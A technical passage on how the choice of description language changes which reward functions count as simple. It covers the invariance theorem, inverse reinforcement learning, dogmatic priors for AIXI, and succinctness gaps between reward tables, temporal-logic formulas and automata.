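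Another reply, from statisticians, is to use a measure that does not depend on the choice of variables. *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians* defends the minimum message length principle, a relative of the two-part code, and states that it is invariant under one-to-one changes of parameters. This invariance is consistent with the reversal. If the observer of positions gives A a probability of 64/65 and then translates everything into changes, A keeps that probability. The reversal occurs only if someone ignores the old probabilities and derives new ones from the lengths of the new tables. The two observers disagree about which prior to start with, and invariance does not settle that.

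Goodman's own reply was *entrenchment*, the idea that people should go on projecting "green" because they have used it in a great many successful predictions and have hardly ever used "grue". This counts against the encoding e, because nobody keeps records of switches that reverse their meaning after the third step. It is a much weaker objection to encoding the state as changes, because people already record things that way. Event cameras report changes in brightness at each pixel, and in the original USB standard a change in the line's level signals a 0 and no change signals a 1. Entrenchment also reflects which words have been useful to people, so an observer of an unfamiliar agent would need some further reason to expect its rewards to be short in those words.

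Another reply, which David Lewis developed, is that some properties are more natural than others, whatever people call them. On this view, one should judge simplicity in a language whose basic terms refer to perfectly natural properties. This test doesn't clearly favor a switch's position over changes in its position. Position seems more natural because a switch has a position at a single instant, whereas a change compares two instants. But physicists include velocity as well as position in the state of a moving body, and a coil of wire produces a voltage in response to changes in a magnetic field, whatever the field's strength. If a coil triggers the robot's payments, changes may be more natural.

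Naturalness is harder to apply to the coffee robot, because requests, deliveries and a flag on a counter are all far removed from fundamental physics. A defender of natural properties could rank such properties by the length of their definitions in perfectly natural terms. That requires a rule for measuring length, so the choice of description language comes up again. The defender can say that this language has the right basic vocabulary, but would still have to show that the rewards of actual agents tend to have short descriptions in it.

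### When the state is already the whole history

Perhaps the observers should record both variables. In *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) treat a failure of the Markov property as a sign that the state space is too small. They write about animals, whose next action often depends on more than the current one. Researchers have found that Markov models accurately describe the behaviour of worms, zebrafish and mice once the state includes hidden conditions. The mouse model that Vastola and Rajan analyse has five hidden conditions, including grooming and social engagement.

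For the switch, the enlarged state is the pair (s, d). A one-state machine that reads pairs has four entries of one bit each, so A and B both take 4 bits. But a new reward that depends on whether d differs from its previous value would still need memory. The observers could add that value to the state too, but a reward that depends on the value before it would then need memory. Only a state that contains the entire history removes the need for memory for every such reward.

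Reinforcement learning on language models starts with a state that contains the whole history. A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the state is the prompt and all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the end of the state. Every step earns 0 except the last, which earns a score for the whole response. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses the same kind of state, with the system's instructions included, and also ends the response if it reaches a maximum length. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) also treats the state as fully observable, but its proposed rewards can accumulate from 0 to 1 during a successful solution and may stop accumulating when an attempt departs from a reference solution.

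Every reward is Markovian here, as with a memory that stores everything, so it no longer makes sense to ask whether Markovian or history-dependent rewards are simpler. Rewards still differ in how much memory a machine needs to compute them if it reads the tokens one at a time. A reward for ending with the correct answer may depend on only the last few tokens. A reward for an even number of tokens depends on every token but requires only one bit of memory, and a reward for repeating the prompt backwards requires enough memory to hold the prompt.

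This measure also depends on when the reward is given. Suppose the robot receives all of A's points at the end of the run. Without discounting, every run earns the same total as before, but a machine that reads positions now has to count the steps on which the switch was on. Using the whole history as the state makes both versions Markovian and hides this difference in memory.

The choice of encoding also matters. If the state is the full list of positions, including the starting position, A gives a reward when the last entry is 1, and B gives a reward when the last two entries differ. If the state is the full list of changes, B gives a reward when the last entry is 1, and A gives a reward when the list contains an odd number of 1s. All four rules are Markovian, but A is shorter to state using positions, while B is shorter to state using changes.

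Text can similarly be encoded as characters or tokens. A machine that reads characters can reward an even number of them by switching between two internal states. A machine that reads tokens would also have to store whether each token has an odd or even number of characters, which takes up to 50,000 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. If the reward is for an even number of tokens, the machine that reads tokens needs only two states, but the one that reads characters would also need the rules for dividing text into tokens.

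## How much does the language matter if it can express any program?

In the tables for the switch, every transition had its own entry, so a change of encoding turned a 2-bit reward into an 8-bit one. In a general programming language, an observer can write the conversion between positions and changes once, as a short subroutine, and add it to any rule. A subroutine can also translate one whole language into another, which limits how much a reward's description length can differ between the two. For simple rewards, though, this limit is much larger than the differences in question.

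### The invariance theorem

Let U(p) be whatever the bit string p describes in language U. The language is universal if, for every other language V that a computer can decode, there is a string v such that U(vp) = V(p) for all p. Ray Solomonoff, who published the idea in 1964, called v the "translation instructions". In practice it is an interpreter for V, written in U. To describe a reward R in U, one can take its shortest description in V and put v in front. If v has c bits, and K and K′ are description lengths in U and V, then

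K(R) ≤ K′(R) + c.

If V is also universal, the same argument gives K′(R) ≤ K(R) + c′, where c′ is the length of an interpreter for U written in V. These two inequalities are the *invariance theorem*. The translation constants c and c′ depend on the two languages but not on R.

Switching from U to V can change both description lengths, so the difference K(A) − K(B) can change by as much as c + c′. The theorem therefore guarantees that the two rewards keep their order only if their lengths differ by more than c + c′, or about 2c if c and c′ are similar.

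Smaller gaps can reverse. Suppose A takes 12 bits in U and B takes 20. In a new language W, the string 0 describes B, and 1p describes whatever p describes in U. B now takes 1 bit and A takes 13. W is still universal, because it can imitate U with the one-bit prefix 1. U needs a prefix of at least 19 bits to imitate W, because that prefix followed by 0 must describe B, which takes at least 20 bits in U. The two prefixes total at least 20 bits, and the gap has moved by exactly 20, from A being 8 bits shorter to B being 12 bits shorter.

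W is contrived, but even in less contrived languages, differences of a bit or two depend on arbitrary details. In *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) point out that some universal languages give every string an even description length and others an odd one.

The same argument applies to changes of state encoding. If a program T converts changes into positions, adding T to any rule about positions turns it into a rule about changes. For the switch, T only has to track one parity bit. But the previous section also gave each of 128 rewards its own encoding, in which that reward became "give a point when e = 1". The converter for such an encoding has to contain the reward, so it can be as long as the description it replaces. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, mentions that predictions depend on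 how one encodes a real problem as bits, as well as on the language, but sets this worry aside.

A suitable language can make the shortest descriptions of a reward's history-dependent and Markovian forms almost equal in length. Bauwens and colleagues describe a way to make chosen conversions take only a few bits, which can be applied here. In the new language, 1p describes whatever p describes in U. The prefix 00 converts the reward described by the remaining bits into history-dependent form, and 01 converts it into Markovian form, with the whole history as memory. Descriptions from U grow by only one bit, and the shortest descriptions of the two forms never differ by more than two bits.

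### How large are the constants?

Andrey Kolmogorov, who proved essentially the same theorem in 1965, doubted that anyone could choose a universal language non-arbitrarily. He expected complexities measured in different reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which is precise enough for his example, the complexity of *War and Peace*.

Leonid Levin observed in 1977 that complexity often appears in an exponent, where only a constant of some tens of bits is acceptable in practice. A simplicity prior is such a case, because a difference of 300 bits multiplies the odds by 2³⁰⁰. Levin proposed a specific universal language and thought that, in one version, the constants relative to other natural choices might not exceed several tens of bits. According to Bauwens and colleagues, nobody seems to have used the language since.

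John Tromp compressed a universal program in combinatory logic, a very sparse programming language, to 425 bits. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* presents a related language whose universal program takes only 232 bits. Each program interprets the language it is written in, so these sizes show how small an interpreter can be, but they are not translation constants between two different languages. The same page does give one translation constant, the size of an 829-bit interpreter for Brainfuck written in binary lambda calculus. Brainfuck is a deliberately minimal language with eight commands. The page leaves the interpreter for the opposite direction as an exercise, so only one term of the sum c + c′ is known.

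For everyday programming languages, the constants are probably larger. Bauwens and colleagues recall that in the era of 8-bit computers, an interpreter or compiler for a language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes. From this, they roughly estimate constants between 10,000 and 100,000 bits.

The table compares these sizes with those of some rewards. Each reward machine is written as a table with one entry for each pair of an internal state and a base state.

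| Object | Bits |
|---|---|
| The two switch rewards, reading positions | 2 and 8 |
| Coffee after any earlier request (2 internal states, 4 base states) | 16 |
| Coffee within three steps of a request (4 internal states, 4 base states) | 48 |
| The set of all prime numbers, in Tromp's language | at most 167 |
| Tromp's universal programs | 232 and 425 |
| Brainfuck interpreter in Tromp's language | 829 |
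| Pascal interpreter, rough analogy | 10,000 to 100,000 |

If both translations took 829 bits, a gap would have to exceed 1,658 bits to guarantee the same ordering in both languages. The 6-bit gap between the switch rewards and the 32-bit gap between the two coffee rewards are far smaller. The gap between the coffee reward and its variant with a password of 10,000 random bits would be large enough, but with constants like those for Pascal, even that ordering could reverse.

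Tromp's work also produced the figure 1,876, which is easy to mistake for a translation constant. It comes from a bound on the cost of describing two objects together:

K(x, y) ≤ K(x) + K(y | x*) + 1,876,

where x* is a shortest program for x, and K(y | x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces y with the help of x*. On Tromp's page the constant is down to 657. The bound is relevant to augmented rewards, because each of them is a pair consisting of an update rule and a reward rule. An observer who describes the update rule first, and then the reward rule with its help, knows only that a joint description is at most 657 bits longer than the total. That slack is also far larger than any of the coffee rewards.

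All these constants are upper bounds on how much languages can disagree. Two languages with a translation constant of 829 bits may still rank nearly all small reward machines in the same order, especially if similar people designed them for similar purposes. The theorem doesn't guarantee such agreement, so it would come from what the languages have in common.

### Rewards whose order becomes stable

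The order does become stable when the gap between two rewards' description lengths can grow without limit. For every n there is an n-bit string that has no description shorter than n bits. Let Bₙ reward coffee only after someone has recited this string, and let A be the ordinary request-based reward. A short program can recover the string by trying candidates on Bₙ until one works, so describing Bₙ takes at least n bits, minus a constant. The length of A stays the same. For any two universal languages, A is therefore simpler than Bₙ in both once n is large enough.

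One has to choose the languages before choosing n. Someone who first picks a million-bit password can still build a language like W, in which the Bₙ for that password takes one bit. But the interpreter for such a language gets longer as the password does, and anyone who read the language's definition would notice the extra length.

Stable verdicts don't systematically favour Markovian rewards. Bₙ is less simple than A, though both depend on history, and it would also be less simple than a Markovian reward for every delivery. Suppose instead that coin tosses decide which of n base states earn a point. This reward is Markovian, and for nearly all outcomes of the tosses its description takes about n bits. A reward for being in the same base state as one step earlier depends on history, but its description stays short however many states there are. In every universal language, the history-dependent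 reward is therefore simpler when n is large enough.

If the two candidates are forms of one reward function, their lengths differ by at most a constant that is the same for every reward, as shown earlier, so the gap cannot outgrow the translation constants in any family of rewards. Requiring the smallest possible memory can add a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of memory states, but that term would reach 1,658 bits only for a machine with more than 2¹⁶⁰⁰ memory states.

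### When behaviour outweighs the language

Observers who compare different reward functions can also watch the robot. By Bayes' rule,

log₂(odds of B over A) = K(A) − K(B) + log₂(P(behaviour | B) / P(behaviour | A)).

If the observer's language favours A by g bits, B becomes more probable than A when the log-likelihood ratio, the last term, exceeds g. For example, a robot might pursue B, the reward for changing the switch, and make the better choice 70% of the time. When it finds the switch on, flipping it multiplies the odds of B by 7/3, which is 1.22 bits of evidence, and leaving it on divides them by the same factor. Each such decision therefore provides an average of (0.7 − 0.3) × 1.22 ≈ 0.49 bits of evidence for B.

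If A has a head start of 425 bits, the size of Tromp's combinator, the observer needs 850 informative decisions to overcome it, at half a bit per decision. This takes about 1,700 steps, because the switch is on only about half the time and the robot's decisions are uninformative when it is off. A head start of 829 bits requires 1,658 informative decisions, and one of 100,000 bits requires 200,000. A warehouse robot could supply that many in a reasonable time, but someone trying to infer a person's preferences about careers or marriage will never see 850 decisions.

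A similar bound holds for an observer who considers every computable pattern instead of just two rewards. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites the result that the number of errors a predictor with a universal prior makes on any computable sequence without randomness is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's description length. Changing the language therefore adds at most a constant number of errors. For a robot that always follows the same computable rule, an awkward language might cause hundreds or thousands of extra wrong predictions before the observer's forecasts become reliable.

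Two pieces of evidence can both be overwhelming even when it is uncertain which is stronger. Bauwens and colleagues suggest measuring how strongly a surprising event counts against the hypothesis that a coin is fair by multiplying the event's probability by 2 to the power of its complexity. A lower score is stronger evidence. An event with complexity 100 and probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ scores 2⁻⁹⁰⁰, while one with complexity 1,000 and probability 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ scores 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the second is more convincing. A change of language that moves complexities by a few hundred bits could reverse this order, but either event would still be ample reason to reject the hypothesis. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of using a specific complexity measure for formal "statistical proofs" in court.

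If the likelihood ratio between two descriptions stays at 1, observing more behaviour doesn't change the preference the language gave the observer at the start. The ratio stays at 1 for two descriptions of the same reward function, and it can do so for different reward functions too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that several reward functions are typically compatible with the same policy. Their *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers agents that don't discount rewards by a fixed factor per step, as seems to be true of people, and shows that such agents' behaviour generally reveals too little about the reward to identify even the correct optimal policy.

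### Observers with limited computing power

The hope that evidence will eventually make the choice of language irrelevant is based on a convergence theorem. A universal prior assigns a sequence of bits roughly the probability that a random program would output it. By the invariance theorem, any two such priors agree within a fixed factor, so they assign probability zero to the same events. A result by Blackwell and Dubins then implies that their forecasts almost surely converge as both are updated on the same data. Neth grants this, but it doesn't help in the short run, because after ten green emeralds some universal language still favours grue.

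No algorithm can compute a universal prior, however, so real observers must use approximations. Neth shows that these need not converge, using a construction by Hilary Putnam. For any computable prior, Putnam builds a sequence one bit at a time. The next bit is 1 if the prior gives 1 a probability below one half, given the bits so far, and 0 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the prior is, but the prior never gives the next bit more than a 50% chance. If it gave the whole sequence positive probability, its forecasts would eventually have to rise above 50%. So the prior gives this sequence probability zero, but another computable prior may give it positive probability.

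The disagreement can last forever. For example, if one observer treats every decision as a coin toss, Putnam's construction produces an endless run of zeros. A second observer gives half the initial probability to endless zeros and half to coin tosses. After 20 zeros, the second observer favours endless zeros by about a million to one, while the first still gives a 1 probability one half and always will. Neither prior is a serious approximation to a universal one, but any two computable priors can differ in this way. Neth cites a result by Nielsen and Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something the other rules out, it must also give positive probability to *polarization*, in which shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement.

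Every computable prior excludes some computable sequence. If we accepted only approximations that rule out the same events, they would all exclude the same computable sequence, whereas the appeal of a universal prior was that it excluded none. Neth therefore argues that defenders of universal priors must either keep convergence and give up on a method that anyone can use, or use approximations and lose the guarantee that the effect of the choice of language will disappear.

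The dilemma is less serious for a short list of candidate rewards. Two observers' forecasts will converge if they share a list that includes the true reward, give every reward on it positive probability, and agree on how the robot would behave under each. Convergence is no longer guaranteed when one of them has excluded what the robot is actually doing. An extreme case would be a robot that could run an observer's program and always do what the observer thought less likely.

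### Observers who act on what they believe

Unlike the observers discussed so far, AIXI also acts. This theoretical agent, proposed by Marcus Hutter, uses a universal prior over all computable environments to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. As of 2015, no invariance theorem was known for AIXI, and Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky choice of language can permanently ruin its behaviour.

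Their *dogmatic prior* can be built for any computable policy π and a small number ε. It mixes an ordinary universal prior with an environment that behaves just as that prior predicts while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. With ε = 0.01, the weights in the proof give this punishing environment about 99% of the probability. If rewards are scaled so that their discounted average lies between 0 and 1, an agent that departs from π can expect at most 0.0099, so it follows π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. While it follows π, the ordinary prior and the punishing environment make identical predictions, so the agent never sees evidence about the punishment and the probability it assigns to that environment doesn't change.

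Requiring short translations doesn't prevent this. With ε = 0.01, a 7-bit prefix is enough to translate programs from the original language into the dogmatic one. The prefix for the other direction has to specify π, ε and the original language, but it may also be short if π is a simple rule. Leike and Hutter suggest that short translations in both directions might limit the bias, but note that this only moves the problem to the choice of a reference language. In one of their examples, an agent earns a point for every bit it predicts correctly, and the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right. The agent follows this policy and does worse than random guessing.

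This could happen to an observer of the coffee robot. Lowering the flag after a request would show whether the robot's reward depends on the flag or on the request, and other observers might settle the question this way in one morning. But an observer in whose language "anyone who touches the flag loses everything" has a short description will never run the test, and could watch undisturbed mornings forever without learning the answer.

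The effect depends on the environment and the horizon. An agent that cares only about the next reward succeeds at predicting sequences whatever its language, since no later punishment can deter it. In a Markov decision process where no mistake is permanent, an agent that looks far enough ahead also comes to act optimally. Forcing the agent to explore can help too. A variant called BayesExp does this, and its average performance approaches the optimum for any universal language, but it has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this formal criterion by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad.

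### Observers who don't know how well the robot plans

The calculations above assumed that the observer knew how often the robot makes the better choice. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe an agent by a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns rewards into policies and includes all the agent's biases. The observer already knows the complete policy and only has to divide it into these two parts.

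Many divisions fit, and some of the worst are among the simplest. Any program for a fitting pair can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward. From the policy, a few more instructions yield each of these pairs:

- a reward that is always 0, with a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward is
- a reward of 1 for each action that the policy prescribes, with a planner that maximises immediate reward
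- the negative of that reward, with a planner that minimises immediate reward

Each pair is therefore at most k bits longer than the simplest pair that fits, where k is fixed. Reversing the signs of both parts of any pair gives another pair that fits equally well and is about as long. For example, if "wants to bring requested coffee and plans well" fits the robot, so does "wants to avoid bringing requested coffee and reliably does the opposite of what it wants". More data cannot distinguish them, because the observer already knows everything the robot would do.

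The result holds for languages in which k is small, meaning that operations such as negation and finding a maximum have short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it fails in other languages, such as one that encodes the intended pair as "0". They consider those languages unreasonable, but how to define a reasonable language is an open problem.

They also conjecture that the intended pair, the one people would recognise as the agent's real goals and biases, is much longer than the simplest. Their reasons are that human biases take a lot of information to specify, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple method for extracting goals from behaviour. A published reply accepts the first result but argues that these reasons show only that the intended pair is complex, not that it is more complex than the policy. The simplest program for a person's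 policy might work by applying that person's actual planner to their actual reward. The bad pairs, which have to include the policy, would then be slightly longer than the intended one. The reply adds that the same reasoning would undermine physics, because one can also divide the history of the universe into no initial conditions and a "law" that lists everything that happens.

One of the paper's authors answered that the intended pair determines both the policy and how far each action falls short of the agent's own goals, so its description must be long enough to generate both. Unless some simple method derives those shortfalls from the policy, the intended pair is considerably longer. Another participant, addressing the analogy with physics, replied that one can predict behaviour without dividing it into a planner and a reward, just as one can predict events without separating laws from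 initial conditions. The division matters when someone wants to know what the agent would prefer, or what would happen under different conditions.

The reply is right that a long description of the intended pair doesn't show that a shorter route to the policy exists. But even if the intended pair is the simplest, its description is at most k bits shorter than those of the bad pairs. In a reasonable language k is small by definition, so a change of universal language can easily reverse the order, and the observer would have to be confident of the language to within a few bits.

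Not knowing how the agent plans also affects whether the inferred reward is Markovian. Armstrong and Mindermann write rewards as functions of the current state and action, and note that putting the whole history into the state covers history-dependent cases. The constant reward in the first of their pairs doesn't need this, because it is Markovian over any base state and any dependence on history is in the planner. The coffee robot's 20 mornings supported a history-dependent reward only because the observer assumed that a robot with a constant reward would toss a coin. Without that assumption, an explanation with a Markovian reward over the base states is within k bits of the simplest explanation, whatever the robot does.

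## How much does the language matter for tables, automata and logical formulas?

The invariance theorem relies on interpreters, and a transition table can't contain an interpreter for logical formulas, however many rows it has. Tables and formulas are *restricted languages*, which can't express every program. Translating a reward from one restricted language to another can add a length that grows with the size of the original description, and sometimes the translation is impossible.

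### Ten landmarks

A robot tours a town with ten landmarks and sees exactly one of them at each step. Once it has seen all ten, it earns a point at every step. The base state is the landmark in view, so the reward depends on history.

A reward machine for this task has to remember which landmarks the robot has seen. Any two different sets need different memory states. If one set contains the town hall and the other doesn't, then visiting the other nine landmarks will complete the tour after the first set but not after the second. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets. The table needs an entry for each landmark in each memory state, and each entry takes 10 bits to name the next memory state, so the table takes 1,024 × 10 × 10 = 102,400 bits. The payments add almost nothing, because the machine pays exactly when the next memory state is the complete set. (A payment bit in every entry, as in the tables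 for the switch, would bring the total to 112,640.)

*Linear temporal logic* can express the same reward far more briefly. It adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". One of its past-time operators is "once": "once p" is true if p holds now or held at some earlier step. If vᵢ means that landmark i is in view, the robot earns a point when

once v₁ and once v₂ and … and once v₁₀.

The formula has ten "once"s, ten names and nine "and"s, which makes 29 symbols. There are 12 different symbols, so each takes log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits, and the whole formula takes about 104 bits. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) uses similar formulas for tasks that involve visiting several places in any order, with one "eventually" clause for each place.

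The formula is the history-dependent form of the reward, and the table is a Markovian form. A simplicity prior based on the lengths of these two descriptions would favour the history-dependent one by more than 102,000 bits, although both give the same reward on every history. In a universal language this gap would nearly vanish, because a short program can generate the table from the formula.

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks whose N parts can be completed in any order. An ordinary reward machine needs 2ᴺ states for such a task, and the agent may have to explore up to N! orders, which is 3,628,800 for ten parts. With 20 landmarks, the table takes 419,430,400 bits and the formula about 263. This gap grows with the number of landmarks, so no fixed translation constant can cover it.

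### Listing the memory or splitting it into parts

The table is long because it lists every set of landmarks separately. One can augment the state without doing that. Give the robot ten flags that start at 0, with one update rule for each:

new mᵢ = mᵢ or vᵢ.

The reward is then "m₁ and m₂ and … and m₁₀". The flags have the same 1,024 combinations as before, but we don't have to write them out. If the rules come in a fixed order, the ten rules take three symbols each and the reward takes 19. The total is 49 symbols of 22 kinds, or about 219 bits. The table uses *enumerated* memory, and the flags are *factored* memory.

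The description with flags is still twice as long as the formula, mainly because each flag appears in both its update rule and the reward. If the language had a single symbol for "a flag that turns on with vᵢ and stays on", the description would shrink to 29 symbols. But this symbol would mean the same as "once", since "once p" is true exactly when p is true now or "once p" was true at the previous step.

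Every past-time formula has a factored version of this kind. For "previously p", a bit stores the last value of p. For "p since q", which means that q held at some step and p has held ever since, the new bit is "q or (p and the old bit)". As Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024) note in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, one can build the factored automaton in time proportional to the length of the formula, while the enumerated automaton can be exponentially larger. So any reward with a short past-time formula also has a fairly short Markovian form, if the language allows factored memory. For the landmarks, the two forms still differ by 115 bits, which a prior would turn into odds of 2¹¹⁵ to 1.

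Planning researchers have used both kinds of memory. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) compares two translations of past-time formulas, both by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove. The 1996 version lists every augmented state and is designed to keep the list as small as possible. The 1997 version adds variables with update rules and passes them to a solver that never lists the states. This translation is crude but quick, and the solver can often ignore irrelevant distinctions.

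*On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues, 2020) describes an intermediate form, automata that list the states but use formulas for the transitions. Suppose the robot could see any combination of landmarks at once. A full table would then have 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 entries. Merging the entries that lead from the same old set to the same new set leaves 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and the ten flags need only their ten rules. But a table filled in at random will almost certainly have no short factored form.

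Levina and colleagues shorten their machines with counters. In their delivery task, an agent collects boxes and a counter tracks how many remain. The machine has only two states before the task is complete, however many boxes there are. A counter is enough because each box disappears from the grid when the agent collects it, so the base state records which boxes are left. On the town tour, a counter with 11 values would work only if the base state showed whether the landmark in view was new.

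But the short machine can't be used directly for learning, because one of its states covers many stages of the task and the agent would keep overwriting what it learned at one stage with what it learned at another. Levina and colleagues therefore expand the counter into a larger machine before training.

### Parity

Formulas do better than tables on the landmarks example but worse on parity. For the observer who records only changes in the switch's position, a two-state table for "the switch is on" takes 8 bits, but no formula of linear temporal logic, however long, can express this reward.

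The reason is a theorem about *counter-free* automata. An automaton is counter-free if, whenever reading a block of inputs several times in a row returns it to the state it started from, reading the block once does too. *Algebraic recognizability of languages* states that temporal formulas can define exactly the sets of histories that counter-free automata recognise. The parity machine returns to its starting state after two changes but not after one, so it isn't counter-free. The landmark machine is counter-free, because seeing the same landmarks again adds nothing to the set of landmarks seen.

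An equivalent condition explains why no temporal formula can define parity. For every temporal formula there is a number n such that, for any k greater than n, the formula can't distinguish k repetitions of a block from k + 1. A formula for parity would have to distinguish them for every k. *Languages recognised by finite semigroups* (2020) works through the parity case, and *Algebraic Characterization of FO-definable Languages of Higher-Dimensional Automata* (2026) uses parity as its standard example of a property these logics can't define.

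| Language | Ten landmarks | Parity of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Enumerated table | 102,400 bits | 8 bits |
| Past-time formula | 104 bits | no formula exists |
| Factored memory | 219 bits | 23 bits |

The 23 bits encode one flag m, its rule "(m and not d) or (not m and d)", and the reward "m". Here d means that the switch has just changed. The description would be even shorter in a language with a symbol for "exactly one of the two".

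This also makes the earlier reversal between the two encodings of the switch more severe. If the observer records positions, "the switch is on" is a formula with one symbol, and "the switch has just changed" takes 11 symbols. If the observer records changes, the second formula takes one symbol and the first can't be written. With tables, the two observers disagreed by a factor of 4,096. With a simplicity prior on formulas, the observer who records changes gives the reward for the switch being on a probability of zero, which stays at zero whatever behaviour is observed.

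Adding the parity bit to the state would reduce the reward to the one-symbol formula "m". So this reward has a Markovian formula over the augmented state and no history-dependent formula in this logic, but someone still has to specify the bit's update rule in another language. One can also choose a richer logic, such as the linear dynamic logic in which Brafman and colleagues write rewards. It adds a way to describe repeated patterns and can express everything that a finite automaton can.

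Even a counter-free automaton may not have a short formula. *From Interpolating Formulas to Separating Languages and Back Again* (2025) reports a construction by Thomas Wilke that turns any such automaton into a formula of first-order logic, which can define the same sets of histories as temporal logic. The formula's length is at most double-exponential in the size of the automaton (the size appears in an exponent of an exponent), and many automata have much shorter formulas.

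### Looking back and looking ahead

The formulas so far look back from the present. Temporal logic also has a future-time version, with operators such as "next" and "eventually", evaluated from the first step of a finished history. Over finite histories, the two versions can define the same sets of histories. But Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023) prove in *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL* that either version can be exponentially shorter than the other, depending on the set.

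Their example becomes a pair of rewards if the robot's base state consists of k yes-or-no features:

- *Homecoming* gives a point if the robot has at some time returned to its starting base state.
- *Revisit* gives a point if the robot has been in its current base state before.

Homecoming has a short past-time formula, with length proportional to k. It amounts to "once, after the first step, every feature had the value it had at the first step". The formula can refer back to the first step from anywhere because only that step has nothing before it. A future-time formula can check the starting base state only at the start. The obvious solution is to list every case: "the robot starts in base state 1 and is later in base state 1, or it starts in base state 2 and is later in base state 2", and so on. With 20 features, that is 1,048,576 cases.

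To show that no future-time formula can do much better, suppose there is one with L symbols.

1. Put "eventually" in front of it. The formula can now start from any step, so it is true when any base state occurs twice.
2. Negate it, so that it is true when no base state occurs twice.
3. Take any automaton that accepts exactly the histories without repeats. It may be *nondeterministic*, which means that it can guess its moves and accepts if some series of guesses succeeds. For each set K of base states, it must accept a history that visits each member of K once and then every other base state once. If it could be in the same state after K and after a different set K′, it would also accept K followed by the rest of K′, and K′ followed by the rest of K. At least one of these contains a repeat. So the automaton needs a different state for each set, or at least 2^(2ᵏ) states.
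4. A formula with L symbols always has a nondeterministic automaton with at most 2^(cL) states, for some constant c. So L is at least 2ᵏ/c.

The published proof omits the negation and applies the counting in step 3 to histories that do contain a repeat. The counting fails there because a nondeterministic automaton can guess which base state will recur, so it needs only 2ᵏ + 2 states. The theorem still holds, because negating a formula hardly lengthens it.

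Reversing time gives the opposite result. Swapping "eventually" with "once", "next" with "previously" and so on produces a formula of the same length that describes the reversed histories. This turns Homecoming into Revisit, so Revisit has a future-time formula with length proportional to k, while every past-time formula for it is exponentially long.

For large k, Homecoming is therefore simpler in past-time logic and Revisit is simpler in future-time logic. Homecoming is also simpler when measured by memory states. A machine for Homecoming needs to store only the starting base state and whether the robot has returned, which takes 2ᵏ + 2 memory states. A machine for Revisit needs to store every base state the robot has visited, which takes 2^(2ᵏ). With five features, these numbers are 34 and 4,294,967,296.

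They are consistent with the general bounds from Aminof and colleagues, under which the enumerated automaton is at most exponential in the length of a past-time formula but can be double-exponential in the length of a future-time formula. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (De Giacomo, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines such automata with Markov decision processes, so the size of the automaton affects the size of the problem the agent must solve.

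Nobody knows exactly how much larger a future-time formula can become when it is translated into a past-time one. The best general method has three stages, each of which can increase the size exponentially, while the proven lower bound is a single exponential. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2026), in *An optimal pastification algorithm for LTL[X, F] and LTL[X,G]*, achieve a single exponential for formulas whose only temporal operators are "next" and "eventually", and show that this is the best possible.

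These theorems concern worst cases. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that the double-exponential growth tends not to occur in practice. In their benchmarks, reversing time often left the smallest automaton about the same size or made it larger, even though the theoretical limit on the reversed automaton's size was exponentially smaller. Still, Revisit is a plausible reward, since a designer might well want to penalise a robot for going over the same ground.

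### Gaps that no computable function bounds

An exponential gap has a known limit, but for some pairs of languages the gap has no such limit. A *pushdown automaton* is a finite automaton with an unlimited stack, of which it can read only the top item. Nondeterministic pushdown automata recognise the same sets of histories as *context-free grammars*, which generate sequences by repeatedly replacing symbols according to fixed rules. Finite automata can recognise only some of these sets, and the comparison here is limited to those.

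Meyer and Fischer proved in 1971 that for any computable function f, even a tower of a hundred exponents, there is a grammar of some size n whose smallest equivalent finite automaton has more than f(n) states. This is called a *non-recursive trade-off* ("recursive" is an older word for "computable"). *Descriptional Complexity of Finite Automata* (Salomaa, Salomaa and Smith, 2024) surveys such results. Juris Hartmanis found the same kind of gap between deterministic and nondeterministic pushdown automata, even when the nondeterministic one comes with a proof that some deterministic one is equivalent. He later developed a general method for proving these results, and Martin Kutrib restated it in a form that doesn't depend on how size is measured.

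The proof is by contradiction. Gruber, Holzer and Kutrib (2009) give a version in *On Measuring Non-Recursive Trade-Offs* that runs roughly as follows. Suppose f were a computable bound. For any grammar of size n, we could compute f(n) and list the finitely many automata up to that size. If any finite automaton is equivalent to the grammar, one on the list must be. For each automaton on the list, we could then search for a history on which it and the grammar disagree. If no equivalent automaton exists, every search eventually succeeds, which confirms that the grammar has none. But no procedure can confirm this for every such grammar, so f can't exist.

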